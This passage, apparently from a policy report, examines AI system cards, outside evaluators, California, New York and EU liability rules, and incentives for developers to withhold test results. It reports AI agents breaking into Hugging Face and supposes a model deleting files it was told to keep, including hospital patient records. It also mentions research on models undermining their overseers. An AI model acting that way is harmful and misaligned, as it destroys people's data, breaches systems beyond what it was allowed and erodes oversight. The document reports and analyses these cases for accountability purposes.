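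In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who believes a system card is wrong might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

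Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. The programme may well meet a weaker pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies hire the outside auditors themselves and have until 31 December 2026 to do so. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist.

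Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. One proposal would stop evaluators working inside one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder for the same people to compare developers. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a misleading sentence in a card that customers are already reading.

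METR, Transluce and Apollo each investigate particular questions, such as whether training encourages a model to undermine its overseers. Their work can expose errors in a system card, but they don't audit the whole card. A developer could truthfully advertise its outside evaluators even if they hadn't checked most of its card.

### What a false card can cost

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

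The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That definition excludes inflated coding scores and most claims about how a model treats users who talk about self-harm. General bans on deceiving consumers still apply to those parts of a card.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, favoured a "trust but verify" approach that included legal protection for outside evaluators. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to use any. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they keep the full version for five years. They also send the state summaries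 of the risks from using their models internally, but the public can't obtain these summaries under California's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It penalizes false statements or missing reports by up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models much more, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Shen and colleagues.

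For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while a 3% fine under EU law would be $300 million. But EU law relies heavily on technical documentation that developers give to regulators, and it requires developers to publish much less. So the threat of a large fine does more to make the documents officials can request accurate than to make the public card accurate.

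Penalties also matter less if nobody enforces them. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. Vague wording also makes penalties harder to impose. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably survive a challenge under California's law, because the company's central estimate was below two.

### How a card could help or hurt in court

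A card can protect its author in other lawsuits, or it can become evidence for the other side. For example, a card might report that, in 3 of 1,000 test runs, a model deleted files it had been told to keep. If a hospital bought the model and it then deleted patient records, the developer could argue that it had tested carefully and warned the hospital. The hospital's lawyers could reply that the developer knew about the fault and sold the model anyway. In American negligence cases, courts generally consider whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable care, and the reported test result is relevant to both.

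The warning is less useful to the developer if a patient sues, because the patient never saw the card and didn't agree to the risk. A drug company can often satisfy its duty to patients by warning their doctors, but many people whom AI models could harm have no one like a doctor choosing the product for them. A system card therefore probably protects the developer better against lawsuits from customers than against lawsuits from strangers, who could suffer most from the worst accidents.

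California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test some of these arguments. The state sued in November 2026 over a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In February, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex had rated that model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The state could cite such a rating to argue that OpenAI knew what its models might do, and OpenAI could cite it to show that it took the danger seriously. The rating would be weaker evidence for either side if a different model carried out the attack.

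### Cards and company filings

A developer that sells shares to the public also has to describe its risks to investors. Anthropic's draft filing in June was confidential, but a public prospectus would let investors and their lawyers compare the risk factors with the system card. Some differences would be innocent. A prospectus lists what could go wrong, so it might include a disaster caused by a model even if the card rated the likelihood "very low". But if the prospectus described a known weakness that the card left out, the company would have to explain why it had told investors and not users.

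Companies that already file with the SEC have told investors little about AI safety. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings, which report single events, from November 2022 to September 2025. The filings were almost entirely about commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety, though the researchers had not yet analysed the full texts. Annual reports mention AI risks more often. One analysis found that 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk factor in 2024. However, SEC staff repeatedly asked companies for specifics.

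Investors sue companies over what they say about AI. *Quality over Quantity* counts 7 class actions over allegedly false or misleading AI statements in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in roughly the first nine months of 2025. It calls this growth nearly exponential, but three such small counts are weak evidence for that.

The researchers propose a new 8-K item for AI incidents that matter to investors, modelled on a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report a serious cyberattack. Such a report would carry more legal weight than a system card, but it would cover only incidents that matter to investors, and a model can seriously harm strangers without much affecting its developer's finances.

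### When saying less is cheaper

Liability can also make a developer say less. Shen and colleagues point out that a company that fully obeys AB 2013 may give evidence to people who want to sue it for copyright infringement. Under American law, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringed, far more than the $2,500 penalty for an incomplete summary. A company can also write a vague phrase such as "publicly available online content", which arguably complies but helps nobody. Over-reporting also costs little, as it did for the bakeries that added sesame to their bread and put it on the label.

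Similar arithmetic applies to system cards. Suppose the model that deletes files has a 1% chance of causing an accident that leads to a $500 million lawsuit. If publishing the test result raises the plaintiff's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the developer's expected cost rises from $2 million to $3 million, so leaving the result out saves it $1 million on average.

However, courts can order companies to hand over internal records. If the hidden result were discovered and concealing it cost the developer another $500 million, leaving it out would pay only if the chance of discovery was below one in five. These numbers are invented, but they show how heavily the incentive depends on the likelihood of discovery.

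A developer could avoid that danger by never running the test, since there would be no result to find. This is probably the worst effect liability could have on system cards. The main protection against it is that a court may treat the failure to test as careless, especially if other developers publish results from the same test. Detailed cards from some companies can therefore increase the legal risk for others that don't test.

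General warnings carry little of this legal risk. A sentence like "the model may take unexpected actions" gives a developer some protection and reveals nothing about what the developer knew. A failure rate of 3 in 1,000 is far more useful to a hospital, but the hospital's lawyers could also use it in a lawsuit against the developer. Fear of lawsuits could therefore make a card longer and less informative, as it probably did with drug labels.

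Evaluators with inside access have the opposite effect, because they make omissions more likely to become public. Anthropic published "not yet by a factor of 2" in August, and METR had published the figure of 1.97 by 5 November.
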